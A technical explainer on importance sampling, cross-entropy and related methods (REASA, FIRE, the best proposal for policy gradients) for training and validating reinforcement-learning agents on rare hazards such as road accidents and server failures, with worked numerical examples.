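# Rare-event importance sampling and cross-entropy methods for training agents on hazards

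## Why does ordinary training miss rare hazards?

An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator can finish training without ever meeting the conditions that would ruin it. Researchers therefore use importance sampling, a statistical technique for studying events that plain random sampling would almost never produce. They sample from altered probabilities that make the event common, then reweight the results to match the original probabilities. The cross-entropy method is one way to find suitable altered probabilities, by repeatedly refitting them to the worst outcomes seen so far. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, list problems in other fields that need such techniques, including lost packets in telephone networks, aircraft collisions, radiation leaking through a nuclear shield and the ruin of insurance companies.

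### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning covers methods for making a sequence of decisions. In the standard setting, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes in detail, an agent interacts with an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a car and the traffic around it. The agent picks an action, such as braking, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters. A run from start to finish is called an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

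The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The value function gives the average return that the policy will collect starting from each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Policy-gradient methods approach that goal in small steps. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes them as gradient ascent, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the average return fastest. The algorithm has to estimate this direction. In the simplest version, it runs a batch of episodes, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the probability of the actions taken, multiplies that by the return that followed, and averages over the batch. Actions that came before high returns become more likely. A kind of episode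 that doesn't occur in the batch contributes nothing to the average.

Most of this training happens in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action, because crashing real cars is dangerous. The simulator also randomly chooses conditions such as the weather, when another driver brakes, and the noise in a sensor. The context is the part of this randomness that the simulator's operator can control. (Murphy uses the word more narrowly, for a hidden parameter that stays fixed through an episode, such as the randomly generated level of a video game.) The natural distribution, p, gives each condition its probability in the environment where the agent will be used. A hazard is a condition or event in the environment that has low probability under p and can cause a large loss.

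Suppose that a child runs into the road in one episode out of 10,000. A fast driving policy earns a return of 10 in ordinary episodes and −100,000 when the child appears, while a cautious policy always earns 9. The fast policy's expected return is almost exactly zero, so the cautious policy is far better. But a batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no child, and in such a batch the fast policy looks better by one point per episode. When exactly one child appears, the fast policy averages about −90 over the batch, which is far below its true expected return. Most batches therefore push the learner slightly toward fast driving, and the occasional batch with a child pushes it strongly toward caution.

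*FIRE* (2022) describes the same problem in a computer network, where a policy decides which server near a moving user should run the user's program and whether to keep a backup copy elsewhere. The hazard is a server failure. If the simulator produces failures only at their natural rate, the learning algorithm may settle on a policy without backups, because storing them brings a penalty in every episode and they almost never help. In the paper's simulations, a conventional algorithm failed to learn a policy that avoids large penalties when servers go down.

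Someone who cares mostly about disasters may prefer to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, rather than expected return. In the driving example with α = 1%, the worst hundredth of the fast policy's episodes contains all the accidents plus many ordinary trips, and averages about −990. The cautious policy still scores 9, so the gap between the policies grows from 9 points to about 1,000, which shows the danger much more clearly. But using CVaR doesn't make the child appear more often, and it makes data scarcer, because only ten episodes in a batch of 1,000 now count towards the average.

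### The cost of waiting

If a hazard has probability p_H in each episode under the natural distribution, it occurs on average once every 1/p_H episodes. But after 1/p_H episodes there is still a 37% chance of not having seen it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p_H episodes.

One sighting is also a poor basis for learning how frequent the hazard is. The obvious estimate, the fraction of n episodes in which it occurred, has a standard error of √(p_H(1 − p_H)/n). Dividing by p_H gives the relative standard error, which expresses the likely error as a share of the quantity itself:

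relative standard error = √((1 − p_H) / (n · p_H))

With the number of episodes n fixed, the relative error grows without limit as the hazard probability p_H shrinks. For a hazard of probability 0.0001, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about one million episodes, during which the hazard occurs about a hundred times. A common hazard also has to occur about a hundred times for the same relative error, but this takes fewer episodes.

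| Probability per episode | Average episodes per occurrence | Episodes for 10% relative error | Chance of no occurrence in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9,900 | practically zero |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 1 million | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | about 100 million | 99% |
| 0.000000001 | 1 billion | about 100 billion | over 99.99% |

The last row is realistic. Rubino and Tuffin put many of the probabilities of interest between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, chiefly in systems where a failure could kill people or cost a great deal of money. They also point out that a short simulation can mislead. If the event never occurs, the usual formula gives a confidence interval from zero to zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. If the event occurs once in a run much shorter than 1/p_H episodes, the estimate is far too high. For example, one occurrence in 1,000 episodes gives an estimate of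 0.001, when the true probability may be a tenth of that or less.

### The curse of rarity

Learning from rare events can be much harder than counting them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events especially harm gradient estimates, because most of the training data carries almost no information about safety but still adds noise.

Their argument divides the data into ordinary events and safety-critical ones. Each sample yields its own estimate of the gradient, Y, and the algorithm averages these. Assume that the ordinary samples cancel out, so that their contribution to the expected gradient is zero. An estimator that replaces every ordinary sample's gradient with zero then has the same expected value as the full average, and its variance is no larger. To say how much smaller the variance becomes, Liu and Feng add the assumption that the typical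 squared size of Y is the same for critical and ordinary samples. Write μ for the expected gradient and P for the probability of a critical event. The variance of a single sample in the reduced estimator is P·E[Y²] − μ², which cannot exceed P·(E[Y²] − μ²), and that is P times the variance of an ordinary sample. The full average is therefore at least 1/P times as noisy. (Liu and Feng define rarity as r = −log₁₀ P and write the factor as 10^r. Their statement that variance grows exponentially with rarity thus means that it grows in proportion to 1/P.)

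Suppose each ordinary episode pushes one parameter up or down by 1 with equal chance, and each hazard episode, one in 10,000, pushes it up by 1. The true gradient is 0.0001, while the noise in each episode has a standard deviation of about 1. Estimating the gradient to within 10% therefore takes about ten billion episodes. If the ordinary episodes contributed zero instead, it would take about one million, the same number needed to estimate how often the hazard occurs.

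Liu and Feng think the equal-size assumption roughly holds at the start of real training, when the network's parameters are random, and they say it isn't strictly necessary in practice. But it can fail. In the invented driving case, an accident's return is ten thousand times the size of an ordinary episode's, so the accidents supply nearly all the variance, and dropping the ordinary episodes would gain very little. Training would also still have to wait for accidents, because filtering only removes noise from data that already contains hazards. Filtering is still useful where its conditions hold, and it is the idea behind the "dense" reinforcement learning that the same researchers developed for testing vehicles.

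Identifying the critical samples is also harder than it sounds. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn against keeping only the crashes. A crash supplies the penalty, but the agent also needs near misses to learn which actions prevent a crash. Much of a crash trajectory may also be uneventful driving before another vehicle does something dangerous, and those steps belong with the ordinary data.

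The problem also gets worse as training succeeds. As Liu and Feng observe, a safer agent has fewer safety-critical events, which leaves it less to learn from. The failure region, the set of contexts or trajectories in which the current policy fails, shrinks even if the hazard itself, such as a child running into the road, stays just as common. An agent that halves its crash rate doubles the average wait for its next crash, and each further improvement takes more simulation than the one before. According to the preprint, a fatality occurs about once in 100 million miles at the safety level of human drivers. Measuring that rate to within 10% by plain driving would take around 10 billion miles, and a vehicle ten times safer would need 100 billion.

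Rebalancing, the usual remedy for imbalanced data in machine learning, has limits. Liu and Feng say that in the perception tasks of autonomous vehicles, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Those methods also start from an already collected dataset. A simulator can get around this because its operator can decide what happens in it.

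### What a simulator can change

Leaving aside randomness in the reward, Murphy's formula for the probability of a trajectory starts with the probability of the initial state. For each step, it then multiplies by the probability that the agent's policy picks the action and the probability that the environment moves to the next state. The simulator determines every factor except the policy's, and its operator can shift those factors towards danger in three places.

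The initial state is the simplest thing to change. The operator can begin an episode with a pedestrian stepping off the kerb ten metres ahead of the car, so the agent practises the emergency without driving for weeks to reach it.

Disturbances are random inputs that arrive during the episode, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of another driver. The simulator might make the car in front brake hard once a minute instead of once a month. When the system under test is fixed and disturbances are the only randomness after the start, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its initial state times the probabilities of the successive disturbances (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*). The operator can therefore compute exactly how unlikely a simulated accident would have been under the normal disturbance probabilities.

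Dynamics are the rules by which one state leads to the next. *FIRE*'s simulator changes these when it raises the probability that a server fails. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) likewise alters the environment's transition probabilities, so that simulated runs reach dangerous states often enough to measure how a fixed policy performs. The distinction between disturbances and dynamics is partly a choice of description, since one can describe any random transition as a fixed rule with a random input. It matters in practice because simulators differ in which of the two they let an operator adjust.

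Any of these changes makes the agent's training world more dangerous than the real one. To correct for this, most methods multiply each sample by an importance weight, which is the sample's natural probability divided by its probability after the change.

### Finding, estimating and avoiding failures

Researchers use much the same machinery for three different aims, and a result for one of them easily passes for a result about another.

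Finding a failure is the least demanding task. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate a stated safety property. One counterexample is enough, however improbable. Engineers often guide the search by having it minimise a quantity such as the closest distance between two aircraft, so that near-collisions lead it towards collisions. A variant looks for the most likely failure, which requires a model of how probable each disturbance is. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods because they tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave other ways of failing unexplored.

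Estimating the probability of failure means working out how often the system would fail under the natural distribution. A search can find a crash without showing whether it would happen on one trip in a hundred or one in a billion. The estimate needs realistic probabilities for the disturbances, and it needs to cover every way of failing that has appreciable probability. If a system has two separate and equally likely ways of crashing and the simulation only ever reaches one, the estimate will tend to be half the true value. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this estimation problem. It uses reinforcement-learning techniques to learn which disturbances to sample and leaves the policy under evaluation unchanged.

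Training the agent to avoid failures is the only one of the three aims that changes the policy. It requires a gradient, and therefore information about which actions would have helped, which neither a list of crashes nor an accurate crash rate provides. Training must also preserve good behaviour in ordinary conditions, because a policy could otherwise avoid crashes by refusing to drive. The disturbances that matter also change, since those that caused failures early in training may be harmless later, when the policy fails in other ways. A method that finds crashes a thousand times faster than random simulation may be an excellent testing tool, but a separate experiment is needed to establish whether an agent trained with it crashes less.

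## How can hazards be sampled more often without changing the objective?

A driving agent that met a child in the road in half its training episodes might learn to drive very slowly everywhere. Importance weights prevent this by adjusting how much each episode counts in the training averages to match how often such episodes occur naturally.

### The importance-sampling identity

Let x stand for whatever the simulator draws at random in an episode, and let f(x) be the quantity to average, such as the loss in that episode. Under the natural distribution p, the average is the sum of p(x)f(x) over every possible x. The proposal distribution, q, holds the altered probabilities from which the simulator actually draws. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum as it was:

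E_p[f] = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) = E_q[(p/q) f]

For continuous quantities, integrals and probability densities replace the sums and probabilities. The right-hand side is an average over samples from q, with each f(x) multiplied by its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). This weighted average has the same expected value as an unweighted average over samples from p. In training, f is one episode's contribution to the policy gradient. The identity holds for each component of the gradient, so the expected update is the same as under natural sampling.

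The division only makes sense where q(x) isn't zero. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) gives the support condition that q(x) must be positive wherever f(x)p(x) is not zero. If a driving simulator oversamples children but never draws black ice, the weighted average converges to a value that omits every loss on ice, and nothing in the samples reveals the omission.

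The condition lets the simulator skip cases where f is zero. This is risky in training because f depends on the policy, and cases that are harmless to the current policy may make a later one crash. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017), which presents a method for training in deliberately altered environments, assumes a proposal that is non-zero everywhere in its proof that learning converges.

### A worked example

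Suppose a hazard has probability 0.001 and causes a loss of 1,000, and every other outcome has zero loss. The average loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Under natural sampling, the variance of a single sample is the mean squared loss minus the squared mean, or 0.001 × 1,000² − 1² = 999.

If the simulator now draws the hazard with probability q_H, a hazard sample has weight 0.001/q_H and weighted loss 1/q_H. Every other sample still contributes zero. The mean stays at 1, and the variance becomes q_H · (1/q_H)² − 1 = 1/q_H − 1.

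| Probability of drawing the hazard | Weight of a hazard sample | Weighted loss | Variance per sample | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 999,900 |
| 0.001 (natural) | 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 99,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Drawing the hazard half the time cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about a thousand. Drawing it every time removes the variance, since each sample then contributes 1. In the first row, the proposal makes the hazard rarer, so the mean is still correct but the variance is ten times the natural variance.

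The same arithmetic applies to the earlier driving example, where a child appears in one episode in 10,000 and the fast policy's expected return is about 9 points below the cautious policy's. Over a batch of 1,000 natural episodes, the fast policy's average return has a standard error of about 32 points, much larger than this gap. If the child appears in a fifth of the episodes instead, those episodes have weight 0.0005 and the others about 1.25. The standard error falls to about 0.8, and a single batch is enough to show that the cautious policy is better.

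### Weights for whole trajectories

With s for states, a for actions and π for the policy, the earlier product for the natural probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose the simulator changes the distribution of the initial state and the dynamics, but leaves the policy alone. The probability under the proposal then has the same form, with q in place of p and the same factors π. Dividing one product by the other gives the weight that Ciosek and Whiteson use:

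w(τ) = p(s₀)/q(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)/q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The policy's action probabilities cancel. Any other factor that the simulator leaves unchanged also cancels, so its value isn't needed. The cancellation requires that the policy being trained also generated the episode. An algorithm that reuses episodes from an older policy has to put the action ratios back.

If the operator changes only the initial state, the whole product cancels and the weight is p(s₀)/q(s₀). The same happens with any context that the simulator draws once per episode. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) writes the probability of an episode as the probability of its context times the probability of the trajectory given that context. Changing how the simulator draws the context changes only the first factor. One of the paper's examples is the hour at which a self-driving car gathers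 training data. If six night hours make up a quarter of natural driving and the operator collects half the data during those hours, night episodes have weight 0.5 and the others 1.5. The operator can compute these weights without a model of how darkness affects traffic.

For a sequence of biased disturbances x₁, …, x_T, the weight is a product of ratios:

w(τ) = ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ)/q(xₜ | sₜ)

Here the operator must know the probability of each disturbance before and after the change, but can treat the rest of the simulator as a black box. Corso and colleagues rely on this to estimate failure probabilities when they can sample from the transition function but can't calculate its probabilities. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* likewise assumes that disturbances come from a known, adjustable distribution and feed into an unknown transition function.

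Biasing the dynamics usually requires more knowledge, because each ratio contains the natural and altered probabilities of the same transition. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, avoid most of this requirement by modelling each transition as a mixture. With a small probability ε, a rare event such as a network failure determines the next state, and otherwise the ordinary dynamics do. The simulator changes only the rate, from ε to ε̂, so a step in which the event occurs has weight ε/ε̂ and any other step has weight (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Neither set of dynamics needs to be known. The method assumes that ordinary transitions never lead to the rare-event states, so the next state always determines which weight applies.

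If a link fails with natural probability 0.001 per step and the simulator raises this to 0.1, each failure has an importance weight of 0.01 and each step without a failure has a weight of 1.11. Over ten steps without a failure, the weights multiply to 2.8, and over long episodes such products can vary enormously.

A reward can't depend on later disturbances, and the later ratios average to 1, so each reward needs to be multiplied only by the ratios up to its own step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) attributes this per-decision weighting to Precup and colleagues, who in 2000 applied it to changes in the agent's actions rather than in its environment.

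Importance weights can't correct for some changes to a simulator. If the dynamics are deterministic and the operator lowers the road's friction, the car reaches states that have probability zero under the original friction, so the weight is zero. Treating friction as a random context with its own natural distribution solves this, because episodes can then be weighted by how likely each friction value is.

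### The best possible proposal

The table raises the question of which proposal has the lowest variance in general. Write μ for the true mean, E_p[f]. The variance of one weighted sample is E_q[(wf)²] − μ², and only the first term depends on q. The mean of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its mean, so

E_q[(wf)²] ≥ (E_q[w|f|])² = (E_p[|f|])²

The two sides are equal only when w|f| has the same value for every x that q can draw. Since w = p/q, the best proposal is

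q*(x) = p(x)|f(x)| / E_p[|f|]

The sampling distribution that minimizes variance draws each condition in proportion to its natural probability times the size of its loss. If losses are never negative, every weighted sample equals the expected loss μ, so the variance is zero. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (2019) points out that a single sample would then be enough.

q* is difficult to use because, for non-negative losses, its denominator E_p[|f|] is the average that the simulation is supposed to find. When the goal is to estimate a failure probability, q* is the natural distribution restricted to failures, and drawing from it requires knowing in advance which trajectories fail. The worked example could include a zero-variance row only because it specified the hazard, its probability and its loss.

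Frank and colleagues note that sampling hazards more often isn't generally enough to reach q* either. In the worked example, the hazard might come in a mild form with a loss of 500 and a severe form with a loss of 1,500, each with probability 0.0005. If the simulator always draws a hazard but keeps the two forms equally common, the weighted losses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the variance is 0.25. For the variance to be zero, the simulator would have to draw the severe form three times as often as the mild one.

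Training faces a further limit because gradient contributions can be positive or negative. *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2025) shows that when f takes both signs, even the best single proposal has a variance of (E_p[|f|])² − μ² per sample, which is above zero. For a quantity with many components, such as a gradient, the proposal that minimises total variance is proportional to p times the length of the vector.

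The formula is still a useful target. Llorente and Martino note that p(x)|f(x)| can be calculated for individual samples even when the denominator is unknown, so a sampler can improve its proposal as results come in. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation* does this one step at a time, multiplying each disturbance's natural probability by the estimated chance of failure after the disturbance, divided by the estimated chance before it. In a small grid world where the agent failed in about four episodes per 1,000, its estimate stabilised after about 8,900 simulated steps on average, compared with 78,300 for plain simulation.

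Poor estimates of where failures lie make the weighted average less precise, but they don't bias it as long as the support condition holds and the weights use the probabilities the simulator actually sampled from.

### Ordinary and self-normalised weights

The estimator used so far, the ordinary one, divides the sum of the weighted losses by the number of samples. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

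ordinary: (1/n) Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ)

self-normalised: Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

In the second version, any constant that multiplies all the weights cancels, so an engineer needs to know only relative likelihoods, for example that one weather pattern is fifty times as common as another.

Self-normalising also removes noise that comes from the weights alone. In the driving example, the cautious policy earns 9 on every trip, but its ordinary weighted return is 0.0045 on trips with a child and about 11.25 on the others. The ordinary average therefore varies with how many trips in the batch involve a child, while the self-normalised average is always 9. More generally, Llorente and Martino show that a self-normalised estimate always lies between the smallest and largest sampled values, whereas an ordinary estimate can fall outside that range.

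Normalising the weights introduces a bias that shrinks as the batch grows. In the worked example, where the hazard is drawn half the time, the sample in a batch of one always has a normalised weight of 1, so the estimate is either 0 or 1,000 and averages 500, while the true value is 1.

Owen explains that self-normalising also requires q to be positive wherever p is, even where the loss is zero, because ordinary episodes contribute to the denominator. If the simulator in the worked example always draws the hazard, the ordinary estimate is exact, but the self-normalised estimate is 1,000 however many samples it uses. No proposal gives the self-normalised estimator zero variance unless the loss is constant. The best proposal for it is proportional to p(x)|f(x) − μ|, which here means drawing the hazard half the time. The large-sample variance is then about 4 per sample, compared with 1 for the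 ordinary estimator under the same proposal.

### When the assumed natural probability is wrong

These methods depend on knowing the ratio p/q. The operator chooses q, but p describes the outside world and is usually less certain. In an article on safety validation, the Stanford AI Lab says engineers can build the disturbance model from expert knowledge or learn it from real-world data. Frank and colleagues assume that the true rate of the rare event is known.

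If the assumed distribution p̃ differs from p, the weights become p̃/q and the ordinary estimate converges to E_p̃[f] instead of E_p[f]. If the operator in the worked example believes the hazard has probability 0.0001 instead of 0.001, drawing it every time gives an estimate of 0.1 with zero variance, even though the estimate is ten times too low. Neither more simulation nor a better proposal corrects this error. Errors also multiply over a sequence. If a crash takes five unlikely disturbances and the model gives each one half its true probability, the estimated crash probability is 32 times too low.

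In training, such an error can change which policy the agent learns. Fast driving is the better policy when the chance of a child appearing is below about one in 100,000. An agent trained with an assumed chance of one in 200,000, when the true chance is one in 10,000, will therefore learn to drive fast no matter how many simulated children it encounters.

The rarest conditions are the hardest to model accurately because the data contain few or no examples of them. If an engineer models wind with a distribution that stops at the strongest gust on record, any stronger gust has natural probability zero, so its importance weight is zero no matter how often the simulator produces it.

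Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, analyse how much such a cut-off matters when the rare event is a large total of many independent random inputs. With light-tailed inputs, such as normally distributed ones, the total usually becomes extreme because many inputs are each somewhat high, so a fairly modest cut-off does little harm. With heavy-tailed inputs, whose probability falls only slowly as values get larger, the most likely cause of an extreme total is a single huge input. A cut-off too low to allow that input can make the estimate miss almost all of the event's probability.

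Standard error bars barely showed this problem in their experiments. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded data, greatly understated the uncertainty for heavy-tailed inputs, even when the number of data points approached one over the probability of the event. Fitting the tail with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for extrapolating beyond the largest observations, helped somewhat but could introduce its own bias.

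## How does an agent learn from reweighted hazards?

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms update their estimates after every step instead of averaging over whole episodes. They need a way to include the importance weight in a single-step update and a way to choose how often the simulator produces the hazard. Frank and colleagues' rare events adaptive stochastic approximation (REASA) algorithm handles both problems. It only evaluates a fixed policy, so later researchers had to work out how to apply the same idea while the policy improves.

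### Weighting a single step

REASA builds on temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value function one step at a time. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm shifts its estimate V(s) part of the way towards a target, r + γV(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. After many visits, V(s) settles around the average target.

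REASA multiplies the target by the weight w from Frank and colleagues' mixture model, which is ε/ε̂ after a rare event and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after a normal step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

The weight keeps the average target unchanged, so the estimates settle at the same values as before.

Suppose a hazard with probability 0.001 gives a reward of −1,000, every other outcome gives −1, and the episode then ends. The state's true value is −1.999. With plain TD learning and α = 0.1, the estimate drifts towards −1 between hazards. When a hazard occurs, the estimate drops by about 100 and takes more than forty steps to return to within 1 of its previous value. If the simulator draws the hazard half the time, the importance weights are 0.002 for the hazard and 1.998 for other outcomes. The weighted target is then −2 after a hazard and −1.998 otherwise, so the estimate barely fluctuates.

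REASA also uses eligibility traces, which pass each step's correction back to states the agent visited earlier. REASA multiplies the trace by another weight at every step, so a correction that reaches back many steps is multiplied by many weights.

### Setting the hazard rate

Drawing the hazard half the time works well in this example because hazards and normal steps contribute almost equally to the state's value. REASA measures these contributions as it learns. For each state it keeps two running averages:

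T(s) = ε × (average target after a rare event)

U(s) = (1 − ε) × (average target after a normal step)

Together they add up to the value of the state. The algorithm starts with ε̂ = 1/2 and then sets the hazard rate to the rare events' share:

ε̂(s) = |T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|)

In the example, T is −1 and U is −0.999, so the rate stays very close to one half. Restricting the rate to between δ and 1 − δ ensures that both kinds of step still occur and keeps the weights bounded.

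The share of value is a good guide when a rare event's outcomes are all similar, but it can mislead when they vary, because T is an average and gains can cancel losses. If a market shock is equally likely to earn 1,000 or lose 1,000, T is close to zero and the algorithm pushes the sampling rate down to δ, although the shock causes most of the noise. The variance-minimising rate would be based on the root-mean-square size of the targets in each group instead of their average. Frank, in a 2009 thesis that extends the work, recommends setting δ to a tenth of the smallest natural rate. With that setting, the simulator would produce the shock a tenth as often as it occurs naturally. The weights would still make the estimate converge to the right value, but more slowly.

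REASA adapts an earlier algorithm, ASA, which Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja published in 2006. ASA sets each transition's probability in proportion to its natural probability times the reward and future value that follow. This can reduce the variance to zero, but only if no reward is negative and the operator knows every transition probability and reward and can change each probability at will. REASA requires control of only the hazard rate, but it does not reach zero variance.

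### What REASA assumes

The operator must still know the true hazard rate and which states count as rare-event states. Frank and colleagues think an algorithm could learn the rate from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

The probability of the rare event also has to be independent of the agent's current action. A child running into the road meets this condition, but a crash doesn't, because its probability depends on the car's speed. An operator therefore has to define the hazard as something that happens to the agent and let the simulator compute whether harm follows.

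Frank and colleagues count an improbable event as a rare event only if ignoring it would substantially change the value function. That effect depends on the policy, which mattered when Frank tried to use REASA for control.

Frank and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the policy's true values in small problems with one stored value per state. They also cover value functions that are weighted sums of state features, for which the estimates converge to the same result as ordinary TD learning. This version uses a single hazard rate for all states.

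### Tests of REASA

The first test used randomly generated Markov chains, which move between states at random without any choice of action. Each had ten regular states and one rare-event state, which the chain entered with probability 0.001. Because ASA can't handle negative rewards, the rare event gave a large reward instead of a penalty, about 10,000 compared with about 1 for an ordinary step.

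Frank and colleagues gave ordinary TD learning far more data than REASA or ASA. Each plotted step represented 2,300 transitions for TD learning, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event, but only one transition for REASA or ASA. Over 5,000 plotted steps, TD learning therefore used 11.5 million transitions. Averaged over 70 runs, REASA and ASA still did better than TD learning. Their errors were almost identical, although REASA, unlike ASA, was not given the transition probabilities.

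The second test was closer to a practical problem. A fixed policy ran a telecommunications network that joined ten North American cities with nine links, adding capacity when a link became 90% full. Since the network had no spare routes, one broken link cut off some cities and led to large penalties for undelivered traffic. Each episode covered ten simulated years. REASA's estimate of the policy's value converged quickly, while the TD estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

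REASA settled on a daily failure probability of 0.155 for the whole network, which means that each link failed about every 54 days instead of every four years. If nine links each fail with probability 1/1460 a day, the natural chance of at least one failure is about 0.0062, so the simulator produced failures about 25 times too often. (The paper gives the natural probability as 0.00896, which would fit a link failure rate of 1/1000 a day.)

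Both tests support oversampling with weights. Neither included a version of REASA with a fixed hazard rate, such as one half, so they don't show how much the adaptive rate added.

### Learning to act

An accurate value function is useful for control because many algorithms alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it. In his thesis, Frank put REASA inside one such algorithm, SARSA, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent now had to build the ten-city network itself. Its learning curve was nearly identical to plain SARSA's, with only slightly less variation between runs.

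Frank traced the lack of improvement to the networks the agent built. It first learned to build far too many links and then to remove the unnecessary ones. Traffic in a densely connected network can go around a broken link, so for most of training link failures, though as rare as before, had no noticeable effect and weren't hazards for these policies.

*FIRE* applies the same approach to Q-learning, which learns the value of the best policy directly. Its target uses the highest-valued action b in the next state:

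Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[w(r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning normally lets an agent explore unusual actions without importance weights. Q(s, a) is the value of an action already taken, so taking the action more often doesn't change the average of what follows, but making server failures more common does. *Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning* (2021) draws the same distinction and says a correction is needed when the operator importance-samples the outside uncertainty that drives the transitions.

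*FIRE* sets the failure rate by REASA's rule, calculating T and U from the current Q-values, so the rate changes along with the policy. The proof that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy relies on the fact that, at any rate, the altered probability times the weight equals the natural probability. The proof covers the version that stores every Q-value separately, but not the neural-network version.

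The paper's simulations used a natural failure rate of 0.01 and, with three servers, a failure penalty of 4,000. Delay penalties ranged from 2 to 10. At the learning rate of 0.05, one unweighted failure can move a Q-value by 200, far more than any difference between delay penalties. If the simulator draws failures half the time, each failure has weight 0.02 and moves the Q-value by about 4.

In a larger simulation with nine servers, the agent learned where to put backups. In one state, the Q-value was about −15 for a backup on a different server from the main program, −75 for no backup, and −81 for a backup on the same server, which would be lost in the same failure. The weighted algorithms also had lower average costs than conventional Q-learning when failures occurred at their natural rate, although they spent more on storage.

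Poor training of the conventional Q-learning baselines probably accounts for some of the cost difference, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. *FIRE* reports that these baselines learned only a uniform or random policy and kept moving programs between servers unnecessarily. One of them had trained without any failures, so rare failures can't explain why it learned so little.

### The best proposal for a gradient

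Policy-gradient methods need a different hazard rate, because they average gradients instead of values. Let g(x) be the vector that an episode with conditions x contributes to the policy gradient. If the simulator draws x from q, the weighted contribution is w(x)g(x), with w = p/q. Its total variance, added up over all the policy's parameters, is

E_q[w²‖g‖²] − ‖E_p[g]‖²

where ‖g‖ is the length of the vector. Only the first term depends on q. By the same argument as for a single loss, with ‖g‖ in place of |f|, it is smallest when w‖g‖ is the same for every sample, which gives

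q*(x) ∝ p(x)‖g(x)‖

The best proposal draws each condition x in proportion to its natural probability times the length of its gradient, ‖g(x)‖. If x covers only the context and the rest of the episode remains random, the proposal uses the root-mean-square length of the gradient in that context instead.

Failure probability is easier to measure than gradient size, but it can be a poor proxy for it. Suppose four road situations are equally common and the policy has a separate parameter for each, which sets the probability b of braking through a standard logistic curve. Braking earns a return of 0, and not braking always causes a crash with a return of −100. A crash contributes 100b to the gradient and braking contributes nothing, so the root-mean-square gradient in each situation is 100b√(1 − b).

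| Chance of braking | Failure probability | Root-mean-square gradient | Share of samples by failure probability | Share of samples for lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 62% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 35.4 | 31% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 28.5 | 6% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.6% | 13% |

In the first situation, the policy nearly always crashes, but a small change to its parameter hardly affects what it does, so the gradient is tiny. Sampling by failure probability would spend most of the simulation there. A crash that no action could prevent has a failure probability of 1 but an expected gradient of zero. A simulator that drew only failures would also leave out ordinary trips, which contribute to the gradient because they teach the agent to reach its destination.

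Failure is a convenient proxy because a simulator can record it without calculating a gradient for every episode. Other training methods use related signals: CeSoR, a risk-averse method by Greenberg and colleagues, uses low returns, and some robot training uses a learned model of how critical a situation is.

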